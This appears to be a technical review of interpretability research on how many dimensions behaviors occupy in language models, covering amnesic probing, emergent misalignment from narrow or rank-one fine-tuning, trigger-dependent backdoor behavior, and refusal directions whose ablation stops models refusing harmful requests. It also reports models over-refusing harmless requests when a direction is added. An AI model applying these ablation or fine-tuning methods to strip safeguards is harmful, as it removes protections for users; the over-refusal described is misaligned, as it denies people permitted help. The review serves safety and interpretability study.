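*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. The method erases a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and checks whether BERT gets worse at predicting words. One control erases the same number of random directions, to check that the damage comes from losing the property. A second control gives the property back as an explicit label and retrains the output layer, to check that the erasure removed little else.

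Two of the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested are yes/no labels: whether a word starts a phrase and whether it ends one. INLP removed 36 directions for the first and 22 for the second, although by the theorem at most one is needed for each. Probes had predicted these labels with 85% and 83% accuracy, yet erasing the labels slightly improved word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3% respectively. Across all six properties, the study found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe could predict a property and how much removing it hurt word prediction.

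Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments with all three erasure methods. BERT's word-prediction accuracy before any erasure was 94.1%. The table gives its accuracy afterward, with the accuracy after removing equally many random directions in parentheses:

| Property erased | Directions, INLP | Accuracy, INLP | Directions, other two methods | Accuracy, mean projection | Accuracy, LEACE |
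|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 779 | 8.7% (4.7%) | 41 | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 765 | 14.6% (4.9%) | 45 | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 240 | 73.0% (90.2%) | 12 | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Activations in the standard BERT model have only 768 entries, so 779 directions can't all be independent. INLP had erased nearly the whole activation. For the first two properties, random erasure did even more damage than INLP, so the experiment gives no evidence that BERT relies on them. Mean projection and LEACE removed far fewer directions, and removing that many at random had almost no effect, so we can attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of the property.

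The second control gave a similar result. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the grammatical relations back as labels, accuracy recovered to 96.8% after mean projection but only to 87.1% after INLP. An inflated dimension count can therefore spoil a causal experiment if the researcher erases every dimension counted.

### Counting variance in misaligned models

*Principal component analysis* finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. Researchers then count how many directions are needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. Because the method doesn't use labels, the largest components may have little to do with the behavior. In the a = 1 example, the first component accounts for 87% of the variance, but 72% of the variance along it comes from N, which is irrelevant to the label.

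In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) applied this kind of count to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a Google model that accepts images and text, on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. A judge model scored its answers to unrelated image questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and only the worst of three answers to each question counted. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 after fine-tuning. They then decomposed the fine-tuned model's activations for misaligned responses. Ten components held 60–70% of the variance, so they concluded that misalignment occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

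This evidence doesn't show that the ten components represent misalignment, because misaligned responses also differ in topic, wording and the image they describe, and all of these contribute variance. To attribute the components to misalignment, one would at least need to know that the original model's activations are less concentrated, and Gulati and Raval don't report that comparison.

If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, the misalignment would lie along one direction, but the variance around the mean wouldn't change, so a component count based on that variance wouldn't change either. Gulati and Raval's formula doesn't subtract the mean, so the shift could appear in its leading components, mixed with everything else the activations have in common.

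They also describe the subspace as low-dimensional at every LoRA rank they tried, while the misalignment score rose from 39 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256. This would be unsurprising if most of the variance came from something other than misalignment. A better test would be to decompose the differences between the two models' activations on the same inputs. Gulati and Raval use the average of those differences as a steering vector. Subtracting it at layer 20 lowered the score from 70.7 to 50.4 at best, so that direction accounts for part of the behavior, but this is little evidence about the ten components.

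In a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter counts components across several misaligned models, using steering vectors from six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three came from another research group and had been trained to give bad financial, sports or medical advice. A fourth was an independent replication of the medical one. Hunter trained the last two, one on profanity and one on malicious answers. The first three components of the six vectors account for 48.5%, 27.7% and 14.3% of the variance.

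Six vectors can't span more than six dimensions, so this count depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The vectors fall into three pairs: the two medical ones (cosine similarity 0.85), finance and sports (0.75), and profanity and malicious answers (0.41). The angle between the average medical vector and the average of the profanity and malicious-answer vectors is 100.2°, and Hunter infers that emergent misalignment has several independent mechanisms.

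The design can't support such a strong conclusion. Both vectors in the last pair come from Hunter's own models, so an apparent difference between kinds of misalignment could be a difference between training setups. Each condition had only one training run, and the vectors came from slightly different layers. Angles, like erasure counts, also depend on the choice of coordinates, because stretching the space suitably can make any two distinct directions perpendicular. The draft is also inconsistent on its main point. Its introduction describes a dominant shared component that explains 60–80% of the similarity structure, but its results section rejects a shared core.

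Hunter's steering experiments are also hard to reconcile with independence. By the draft's measure, Hunter's vectors were 57–64% effective on the other group's models, even though they were nearly perpendicular to those models' own vectors. The other group's vectors were only 12–15% effective on Hunter's models. Two vectors can be almost perpendicular and still push a model toward similar behavior if later layers respond to both.

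## Evidence from weight updates: restricted training and the spectrum of free training

A fine-tuned model differs from the original only in its weights, so researchers can also look for dimensions in the weight change ΔW. One method is to cap the rank of ΔW before training. If the behavior still appears, the cap is an upper bound on the rank needed to produce it. Researchers can also train without a cap and decompose ΔW afterward, which shows what training changed, but this may be more than the behavior required.

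### Where the low-rank hypothesis came from

The idea that learning a task takes few dimensions is older than LoRA. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), Li and colleagues set a network's weights to θ0 + Pz, where θ0 holds the starting weights and P is a fixed random matrix, and trained only the k numbers in z. A task's *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest k that reaches a chosen share of the performance from training all the weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the idea to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA in 2021, drew on both papers when they hypothesized that fine-tuning updates have a low "intrinsic rank".

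But intrinsic dimension and rank measure different things. With k = 1, training can only move the weights along one random line, yet a random change to a weight matrix almost always has full rank. So the earlier results suggested the low-rank hypothesis without implying it.

### Misalignment from a single rank-one adapter

In 2025, Turner and colleagues induced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained on bad financial advice because it had produced the strongest misalignment of the five datasets Turner and colleagues supplied. At every 25th saved checkpoint, a judge model scored 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The share of misaligned answers jumped soon after training began, so a single rank-one change is enough to misalign this model with this dataset.

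A rank limit restricts how many directions a weight update can have, but not how large the update can be. LoRA multiplies its update by a constant, which was 256 for this adapter.

Turner and colleagues had also reported a sharp transition during training, when the adapter's vectors abruptly changed direction. Rao and colleagues looked for it by measuring the displacement from each vector's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine similarity between these two displacements is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed. They found a spike near step 200, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the vectors oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The behavioral result is therefore better supported than the proposed sign of it in the adapter.

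Answer length also confounded one of Rao and colleagues' results. At first, training on 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and more bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

The upper bound also depends on the training setup. Drake and Eberstadt tried several LoRA ranks on Qwen2.5-14B and found broad misalignment in at most about 2% of answers at each one. In the 32B model, however, rank one had the strongest effect.

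### What a rank-one change adds to the residual stream

A rank-one update ΔW = baᵀ changes a matrix's output from Wx to Wx + (a·x)b. Some matrices write directly to the residual stream. One is the down-projection, the last matrix in an MLP. If the update is to such a matrix, the residual-stream vector h changes by:

Δh = (a·x)b

The direction b is the same for every token, but the amount a·x depends on the input and can be large, zero or negative. Additive steering adds the same vector with the same strength wherever a researcher applies it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares it to training a single bias vector, a constant that a layer adds to its output. A rank-one adapter can do anything that a steering vector at the same point can do, as long as some a gives a·x the same value on every input. It can also learn to vary the strength of b with the input.

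The formula applies only when the matrix's output goes directly into the residual stream, but Google's Gemma 3 normalizes an MLP's output before adding it there. Normalization divides the whole vector by its size, so adding a multiple of b also rescales everything else in the output. The resulting change includes a component along the original output, and the direction of that component differs for each token.

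The formula does not hold at all for several other matrices. Attention compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens to set how much information to take from each. A rank-one update to the query matrix changes the attention score for earlier token j in proportion to (a·x)(b·kⱼ), where kⱼ is that token's key. This alters the mix of information that reaches the residual stream, so the direction of the change there depends on what the earlier tokens contain. The same is true of an update to the key matrix.

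Many MLPs also have a gate matrix, which produces one number per neuron. That number passes through a nonlinear function and then multiplies the neuron's signal. A rank-one change to the gate can affect different neurons for different inputs, so it can change the MLP's output in many directions.

When several layers have adapters, each adapter adds its own direction, and the later ones read activations that the earlier ones have changed. A single adapter on a down-projection matrix keeps the change in activations on one line only until the next nonlinear step, as the ReLU example showed. So "rank one" describes the change in activations only at the output of one suitable matrix.

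### How closely adapters resemble steering vectors

Training may not use all the directions an adapter allows. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that draw conclusions their training examples never state. For example, a model trained on choices between risky and safe options may describe itself as risk-seeking.

Researchers trained rank-64 adapters on one down-projection matrix of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vectors that an adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter used little more than one direction on these two texts, although its rank allowed 64.

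Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch, and these did at least as well as the adapters on every task without a backdoor. In the backdoor task, the model had to choose the risky option only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. With a steering vector, the model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though the researchers added the vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. Their preliminary evidence suggests that later attention layers made the vector's effect depend on the trigger. Adding the same vector every time can thus produce behavior that depends on the input, because the rest of the model responds to the vector differently in different contexts.

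More capacity didn't always help. In one task, the model had to work out which city a code name stood for, and in another, which mathematical function. It almost never succeeded with adapters in all layers, but with an adapter in one well-chosen layer it often succeeded in the function task and sometimes in the city task.

Emergent misalignment fits the steering-vector account less well. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, training a single-layer adapter on insecure code causes it when the adapter is in layer 21 or 41, but has almost no effect when it is in layer 51. Averaging the changes that a rank-32 adapter makes to its layer's activations gives a steering vector that also misaligns the original model. But the vector must be multiplied by 20 to 150, depending on the layer, to match the adapter's level of misalignment, and the steered model is then less coherent than the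 fine-tuned one.

This shortfall might mean that misalignment needs several directions. It might equally mean that the size of the shift has to vary from token to token, which is possible with a rank-one adapter but not with an average.

### Thirteen parameters, but not rank one

Update rank is easy to confuse with the number of parameters that training adjusts. An ordinary rank-one adapter for a d × k matrix has d + k parameters. Across Llama 3 8B, that comes to at least three million, according to Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, can work with a single parameter. It replaces each weight matrix W with:

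W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Σ holds the r largest singular values of W, and U and V hold the corresponding singular vectors. Each Pᵢ is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, …, vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share.

Morris and colleagues set r to 2 in their main experiments, so the update to each adapted matrix generally has rank two, no matter how few parameters training adjusts. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and LoRA usually adapts seven matrices in each, so training one shared parameter would make rank-two updates to 560 matrices. Each update would have a higher rank than those of an ordinary rank-one adapter with millions of parameters.

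Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to math problems. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised its average score on six benchmarks from 40.3 to 55.2, and training only 13 parameters raised it to 50.1, about two-thirds of that improvement.

The paper's headline result is harder to interpret. With 13 trained parameters, the model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, up from 76% according to the text. But the results table lists 88.2% for the 7B model before this training and 76.0% for the smaller 3B model, so the gain may have been about three points instead of fifteen.

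The number of parameters needed to learn a skill also depends on the training method, so a minimum found with one method doesn't measure the skill alone. On GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions make the model learn every detail of their wording, whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives it at most one bit of information per attempt.

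The opposite combination, few parameters and a high rank, is also possible. In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) trained a random 0.048% of the parameters of Mistral 7B, about as many as in the rank-8 LoRA adapters they used for comparison. This is about two entries per row in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and such an update typically has a rank in the thousands. The sparsely trained model scored within two points of LoRA on all seven language-understanding tasks. In a smaller Gemma model, however, LoRA was clearly better on several tasks, scoring 69.0% against 57.8% on one of them.

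### Failure at a low rank

If a behavior doesn't appear at rank one, a rank-one solution may still exist that training failed to find.

*When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (Zhao, Han and Hovy, 2026) shows that a low score with rank-one adapters doesn't necessarily mean a task needs more than one direction per matrix. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2, a model that takes images and text, to write captions, and scored them with CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Standard rank-one adapters in six layers scored 98.08, and rank-8 adapters scored 138.49. The rank-one score rose to 140.59 when they changed only the starting point, setting the rank-one vector b along the average difference between text and image activations.

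### Three measures of an unrestricted update

Researchers who train without a restriction describe ΔW by its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . The *exact rank* is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The *energy at rank r* is the share of the squared size in the r largest pieces:

E(r) = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The *effective rank* at a 95% cutoff is the smallest r for which E(r) reaches 95%. Other definitions exist, and a related measure, the stable rank, is the total energy divided by σ₁².

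Suppose ΔW has one singular value of 10 and 400 singular values of 1. Its exact rank is 401, and its total energy is 100 + 400 = 500. The largest piece accounts for 20% of the energy, and the largest 128 account for 227/500, or 45.4%. Reaching 95% takes 376 pieces, but the stable rank is 5. If the behavior depends on the largest piece alone, a rank-one update is enough to produce it.

### What free training does

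Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight matrix by an update of full or almost full rank. Rios and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B with the pretrained originals. The change to every MLP matrix had full rank, 2,048 in Gemma and 4,096 in Mistral, as did the change to every key and value matrix. In Gemma, the changes to the query and attention-output matrices were at most 46 short of full rank. The one clear exception in Gemma was the token-embedding matrix, whose change had a rank of 97 out of a possible 2,048. Rios and colleagues infer that LoRA succeeds because it limits the model's capacity, not because low rank itself matters.

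Exact rank is weak evidence for this because it counts every nonzero component of the change, however small. Models such as these round each weight to 16 bits, and a rank-one change plus rounding errors would also usually have full rank.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) used measures that take size into account in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to handle travel bookings by following a 14-step flowchart. After full fine-tuning, the changes to its 252 weight matrices had a mean effective rank of 888. The paper doesn't give the formula for effective rank, and the choice of formula can make a very large difference, as the numerical example shows. The energy at rank 128 was 42.5%. In two 8B models trained on other procedures, the mean effective ranks were 761 and 1,026.

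They also trained LoRA adapters on the same conversations. A judge model rated how well each model carried out the procedure, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Training | Task success | Energy of the full update at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 2.50 | 16.6% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 2.54 | 22.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 2.44 | – |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 2.10 | 42.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.11 | 100% |

Dennis and colleagues conclude that the task requires high-rank changes and that LoRA fails because its rank is too low. They cite the Eckart–Young theorem, by which no matrix of rank r can capture more of ΔW's energy than ΔW's r largest singular components do. The theorem limits how well an adapter can copy that particular update, but not how well it can perform the task, since a different update of much lower rank might produce the same behavior.

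Their own results count against a shortage of rank as the explanation. A rank-128 adapter can make every update that a rank-32 adapter can, so lack of capacity can't explain the fall from 2.54 to 2.10. The rank-32 adapter also had a lower loss on unseen conversations than full fine-tuning did (0.81 against 0.89). Dennis and colleagues reasonably infer from this that the adapter wasn't simply undertrained. But it also suggests that the adapter had enough capacity to learn what the training objective rewarded, and that training produced a solution that was worse at following procedures.

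The LoRA runs used only one learning rate, and the gap was much smaller under a second judge model, which scored rank 32 at 3.64 and full fine-tuning at 4.32. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA under both judges, so the practical result still stands, but it doesn't establish what rank the procedure needs.

### Measured rank as a guide to the rank required

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) compared the two kinds of experiment in the same model. They trained a 31-million-parameter transformer on artificial facts, each linking a subject to an object through a relationship, and then fine-tuned it to change some of those facts. They defined effective rank as the rank needed to capture 95% of the update, with a maximum possible value of 256.

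Changing one fact by full fine-tuning produced weight updates with effective ranks below 40. Changing ten facts produced much higher ranks, especially in the MLPs, even when all ten changes were identical. But a rank-32 LoRA adapter could make ten identical changes, and a rank-64 adapter could make ten different ones. When Iofinova and Alistarh changed ten facts by fine-tuning only some of the model's layers, the effective rank of the updates fell, in some cases by a factor of ten, and the edits could still succeed. They conclude that the measured rank of a full update does not help in choosing a LoRA rank.

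Restricting the rank can also change what the model learns. In one experiment, Iofinova and Alistarh took two relationships that always had matching values and trained the model to forget the first. Low-rank updates tended to erase the second as well, while full fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. A low-rank update may therefore be a different solution with different side effects, rather than a compressed copy of the full update.

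### Energy and function

Removing parts of a free update and retesting the model can show directly which parts matter. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, using models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They start from an earlier finding that the largest singular component of each update preserves nearly all of the gain in reasoning, even though it holds little of the update's energy.

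This works only if researchers scale the piece up to the size of the whole update. In the example with singular values of 10 and 1, that means multiplying the largest piece by √5, or about 2.24. The enlarged piece isn't part of the original update, so its success shows that one rank-one update per matrix is sufficient, but not that the trained model relied on that piece alone.

Ye and colleagues also applied the cut during training. Every ten steps, they kept only the largest piece of the accumulated update. The model received clearly lower rewards on the training problems, but its accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower.

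But the smaller pieces also affected behavior. Ye and colleagues took five finished models and kept only the largest piece of each update, scaled up. Scores on a safety benchmark fell in four of the five, for example from 77.4 to 73.2 in one 7B model. Scores for following instructions also fell in four. The safety score rose, from 45.2 to 66.1, in a model whose training had included supervised fine-tuning. So the rank that suffices depends on which behaviors the researcher tests.

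The dominant directions of a weight update also aren't necessarily specific to the behavior being studied. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares these directions across different kinds of fine-tuning. If safety had its own subspace in the weights, updates that make a model safer and updates that make it more harmful should share it. All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the strongest overlap was between harmful updates and ordinary useful ones. The dominant directions seem to reflect fine-tuning in general, so their number doesn't measure how many dimensions safety has.

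### From a rank-one update to a one-dimensional representation

A rank-one update can be enough to produce a behavior that the model represents in more than one dimension, because ΔW is only the difference between two models' weights. The original weights W still do most of the computation, and ΔW may only need to activate abilities that are already there. In the three-context model, for example, a rank-one update switched on a behavior whose triggers spanned three dimensions.

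Morris and colleagues suggest that the model in TinyLoRA already had the mathematical knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. The 13 dimensions describe the weight update, not the model's knowledge of mathematics. Wang, Engels and colleagues propose a similar explanation for out-of-context reasoning, in which the original model already represents the relevant concept and fine-tuning pushes its activations toward that representation.

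Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied whether fine-tuned models can describe their own new habits, such as taking risks or writing insecure code. With a rank-one adapter on a single down-projection matrix, the model described itself correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. With rank-32 adapters in every layer, the figures were 100% and 82%.

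When Bozoukov and colleagues trained separate copies of the same model on the two tasks, the adapters' output directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.02. This is weak evidence that self-awareness involves more than one direction, because Wang, Engels and colleagues found low similarities even between steering vectors trained for the same task from different random seeds. Removing the code direction from the risk vector left the risk vector's effect almost intact, but that was nearly certain in advance because the two were almost orthogonal.

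A more informative test applies one task's vectors to the other task. Vectors from the risk task produced correct self-descriptions about code in at most 22% of answers, and vectors from the code task did so for risk in at most 11%. Each task's own vectors achieved at least 76%. One direction was therefore enough for each kind of self-description, but no direction that Bozoukov and colleagues tested worked for both.

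## Evidence from interventions: how many directions control refusal

Studies of weight updates can show that a small change is enough to produce a behavior, but not which activations the behavior depends on. To find that out, researchers change activations while the model runs and count the directions they need to change. They have done this most thoroughly for refusal, where their counts range from one to more than five, in large part because they are counting different things.

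### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, and kept the direction that worked best both when added and when ablated. Ablating this direction largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, as when one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

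They call this direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal, which is a causal claim. In this report's terms, the causal dimension of refusing harmful requests is one, for both addition and ablation. It can't be lower, because intervening on no directions changes nothing. To refute the result, someone would have to show that one direction isn't enough, for example in other models or for other kinds of refusal. Finding more directions that work wouldn't refute it, because one would still be enough.

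Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, and they don't claim that the direction is unique or that it holds all the information about refusal. A direction can be necessary without being unique, just as a car needs both fuel and a battery to start. They also say that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Ablating it barely changed scores on general-knowledge and math tests, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

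### How later papers restate it

Some later papers keep to the original claim. Wang, Miehling and colleagues write that a single vector can mediate refusal under both interventions. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, say that they explain how one such direction arises and make no claim about "the full refusal subspace". They are less careful in their abstract, where they conclude that refusal is "not diffusely encoded across a transformer". That is a claim about representation, and evidence about one direction can't establish it.

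*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also restates the earlier result, saying that "the single direction" mediates refusal. The word "the" implies that there is only one such direction, while the earlier result was that at least one exists.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as refusal being "captured by a dominant linear direction". This wording suggests that most of the refusal-related variation in the activations lies along one direction, but Arditi and colleagues didn't measure this. Sharma and colleagues then model each behavior as a two-dimensional subspace. They chose two dimensions, rather than measuring the number, because they consider one direction too simple and found that larger subspaces had more side effects on other behaviors.

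The opposite error is to infer how many directions control a behavior from how many its representations occupy. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more principal components to reach 80% of the variance than refusals of harmful ones. The paper infers that ablating a few directions may miss what drives refusals of harmless requests. That may be true, but the extra components may simply reflect more varied topics, as with the variance counts for misaligned models.

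### Cones of refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known challenge to the single-direction account. The researchers search for directions using optimization instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction must make refusal more likely, and ablating it must stop the model from refusing harmful requests while leaving its responses to harmless ones nearly unchanged.

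The directions they found were about as effective under ablation as the difference in means. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the two scored 80.3% and 79.7% on a measure of compliance with harmful requests. But the new directions reduced performance on TruthfulQA by 40% less on average. So the difference in means isn't the only direction that controls refusal, or the most selective one.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. They searched for N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every direction in the following set has both properties:

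C = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one is positive}

This set is a *cone*, and N is its dimension. With N = 2, it is a quarter of a plane, bounded by b₁ and b₂. The coefficients can't be negative because the vectors' effects could cancel out in a mixture such as b₁ − b₂. During the search, Wollschläger and colleagues tested random directions from inside the cone, and also tested the basis vectors because they lie on its edges and tend to fail first.

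They evaluated each finished cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating each one separately. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. These models came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The larger cones fit the definition less well. As the dimension grew, the weakest sampled directions lost much of their effect, especially in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions leveled off at four. Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it, and most directions induced it even in high-dimensional cones.

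### Directions that suffice and directions required

A five-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, and ideally each one controls refusal by itself. The cone's dimension describes how varied these directions are. Causal dimension is the number of directions required to control refusal, so it is one if any direction in the cone works alone.

The cones therefore support the claim that a single direction is enough to control refusal, but they refute the stronger claim that only one direction can do it. A model can have a five-dimensional cone in which each direction is enough on its own.

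An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose harmful prompts have the activation (1, 1), harmless prompts have (0, 0), and the model refuses when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. Ablating only the first coordinate leaves (0, 1), whose sum is 1, so the model no longer refuses. Ablating only the second coordinate has the same effect.

In fact, every direction between them works too. Let v = (p, q) be a unit vector with p and q at least zero. Ablating v changes the sum for a harmful prompt from 2 to:

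2 − (p + q)² = 1 − 2pq

This is never more than 1, so refusal stops. Adding 2v to a harmless prompt gives a sum of 2(p + q), which is at least 2, so refusal starts. The directions that control refusal form a two-dimensional cone, but one direction is enough to start or stop it. Whether the model refuses depends on a single number, x₁ + x₂.

The example extends to any number of dimensions. If there are N coordinates, harmful prompts are at (1, …, 1) and the threshold is N − 0.5, the cone has N dimensions, but the decision still depends on one sum. We therefore can't use the dimension of a cone to infer how many variables the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

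In this kind of model, the size of the cone depends on how far harmful prompts are above the threshold. If stopping refusal requires removing at least a fifth of the sum, at most five perpendicular directions can each stop it, because together they can't remove more than the whole sum. This could explain why Wollschläger and colleagues saw weaker effects in larger cones, but real networks are nonlinear, so there may be other explanations.

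### Independent directions and independent mechanisms

Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether different refusal directions act on different mechanisms. Directions can be perpendicular without doing so, because later layers can make one depend on the other. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

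They therefore propose a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions λ and μ meet it if ablating one doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other. Let x be the normal activation at a given layer, and x_μ and x_λ the activations there when the model runs with μ or λ ablated. At every layer considered, the condition is:

cos(x, λ) = cos(x_μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x_λ, μ)

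The search enforces this approximately, by penalizing changes in these cosine similarities.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. Each affected refusal more than a random direction did, but directions found later had weaker effects. The first stopped refusal only about 36% of the time.

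Ablating several directions together was more effective than ablating one. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with each added direction, exceeded that of the difference in means at four directions, and improved little after that. Combining differences in means from several layers did not produce a similar gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

These results show that the directions aren't copies of one another, but they are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. In the two-coordinate example, ablating x₁ leaves x₂ unchanged, and ablating both lowers the sum further than ablating either one. But both coordinates contribute to the same sum, which is compared with a single threshold. Representational independence is about whether a direction remains in the activations, so two independent directions could still contribute to a single decision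 later.

In Gemma 2 2B, it took four of these weaker directions to exceed the effect of one difference-in-means direction. This does not mean that controlling refusal requires four directions, because the number depends on which directions the researcher starts with.

### Refusals for different reasons

The experiments so far mostly concern harmful requests, but models also decline requests for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. Six involve safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two involve the model's limitations, such as requests to transcribe audio or questions that treat the model as a person. Two involve requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

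In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, Joad and colleagues computed a difference in means for each category from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. They describe cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6 between categories as typical in Gemma. The median of the 55 pairs is 0.57, and the similarities range from −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, since repeating the calculation with other prompts from the same category gave average similarities above 0.95.

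A cosine similarity near 0.5 is hard to interpret, because we'd expect it even if two kinds of refusal differed from each other as much as they differ from ordinary answers. Ten of the 11 directions use harmless prompts from the same pool, so they share roughly the same starting point. If the averages for two refusal categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5.

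#### Adding the category directions

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations on 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. At the highest strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse roughly 90% or more of both kinds. Joad and colleagues conclude that steering along any of them acts as one shared control.

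But when a model refuses nearly everything, its refusal rate can't differ much between directions. The directions have broadly similar effects but aren't interchangeable. At 60% of that strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of harmless prompts, while the directions for hate speech, crime and professional advice made it refuse all of them. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate on harmful prompts at 50%, the same as without steering. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical behavior appears only at high strength.

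These directions also affect the reason a model gives for refusing. In Gemma, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals that all cited the model's limitations. The direction for professional advice produced refusals that all cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less consistent in Llama, where the first direction most often produced refusals that cited safety. One direction may therefore be enough to control whether a model refuses, but not which reason it gives.

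#### Ablating a safety direction

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Joad and colleagues ablated one direction derived from safety refusals and tested 47 prompts per category, all of which Gemma had refused before the ablation. Gemma then refused none of the prompts about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34–45% of the prompts in the four categories unrelated to safety.

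Joad and colleagues summarize the refusal remaining after ablation as roughly 0.3–0.5 across the three models, but the full range is 0.11 to 0.49. Only Gemma's figures allow a comparison before and after ablation, because Gemma's refusals determined which prompts all three models received. Ablating the safety direction also didn't cleanly separate safety refusals from others. Llama still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety category, and Gemma lost more than half of its refusals in every category unrelated to safety. The different kinds of refusal seem to share part of their mechanism, but one safety direction doesn't control all of them.

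#### A direction from mixed categories

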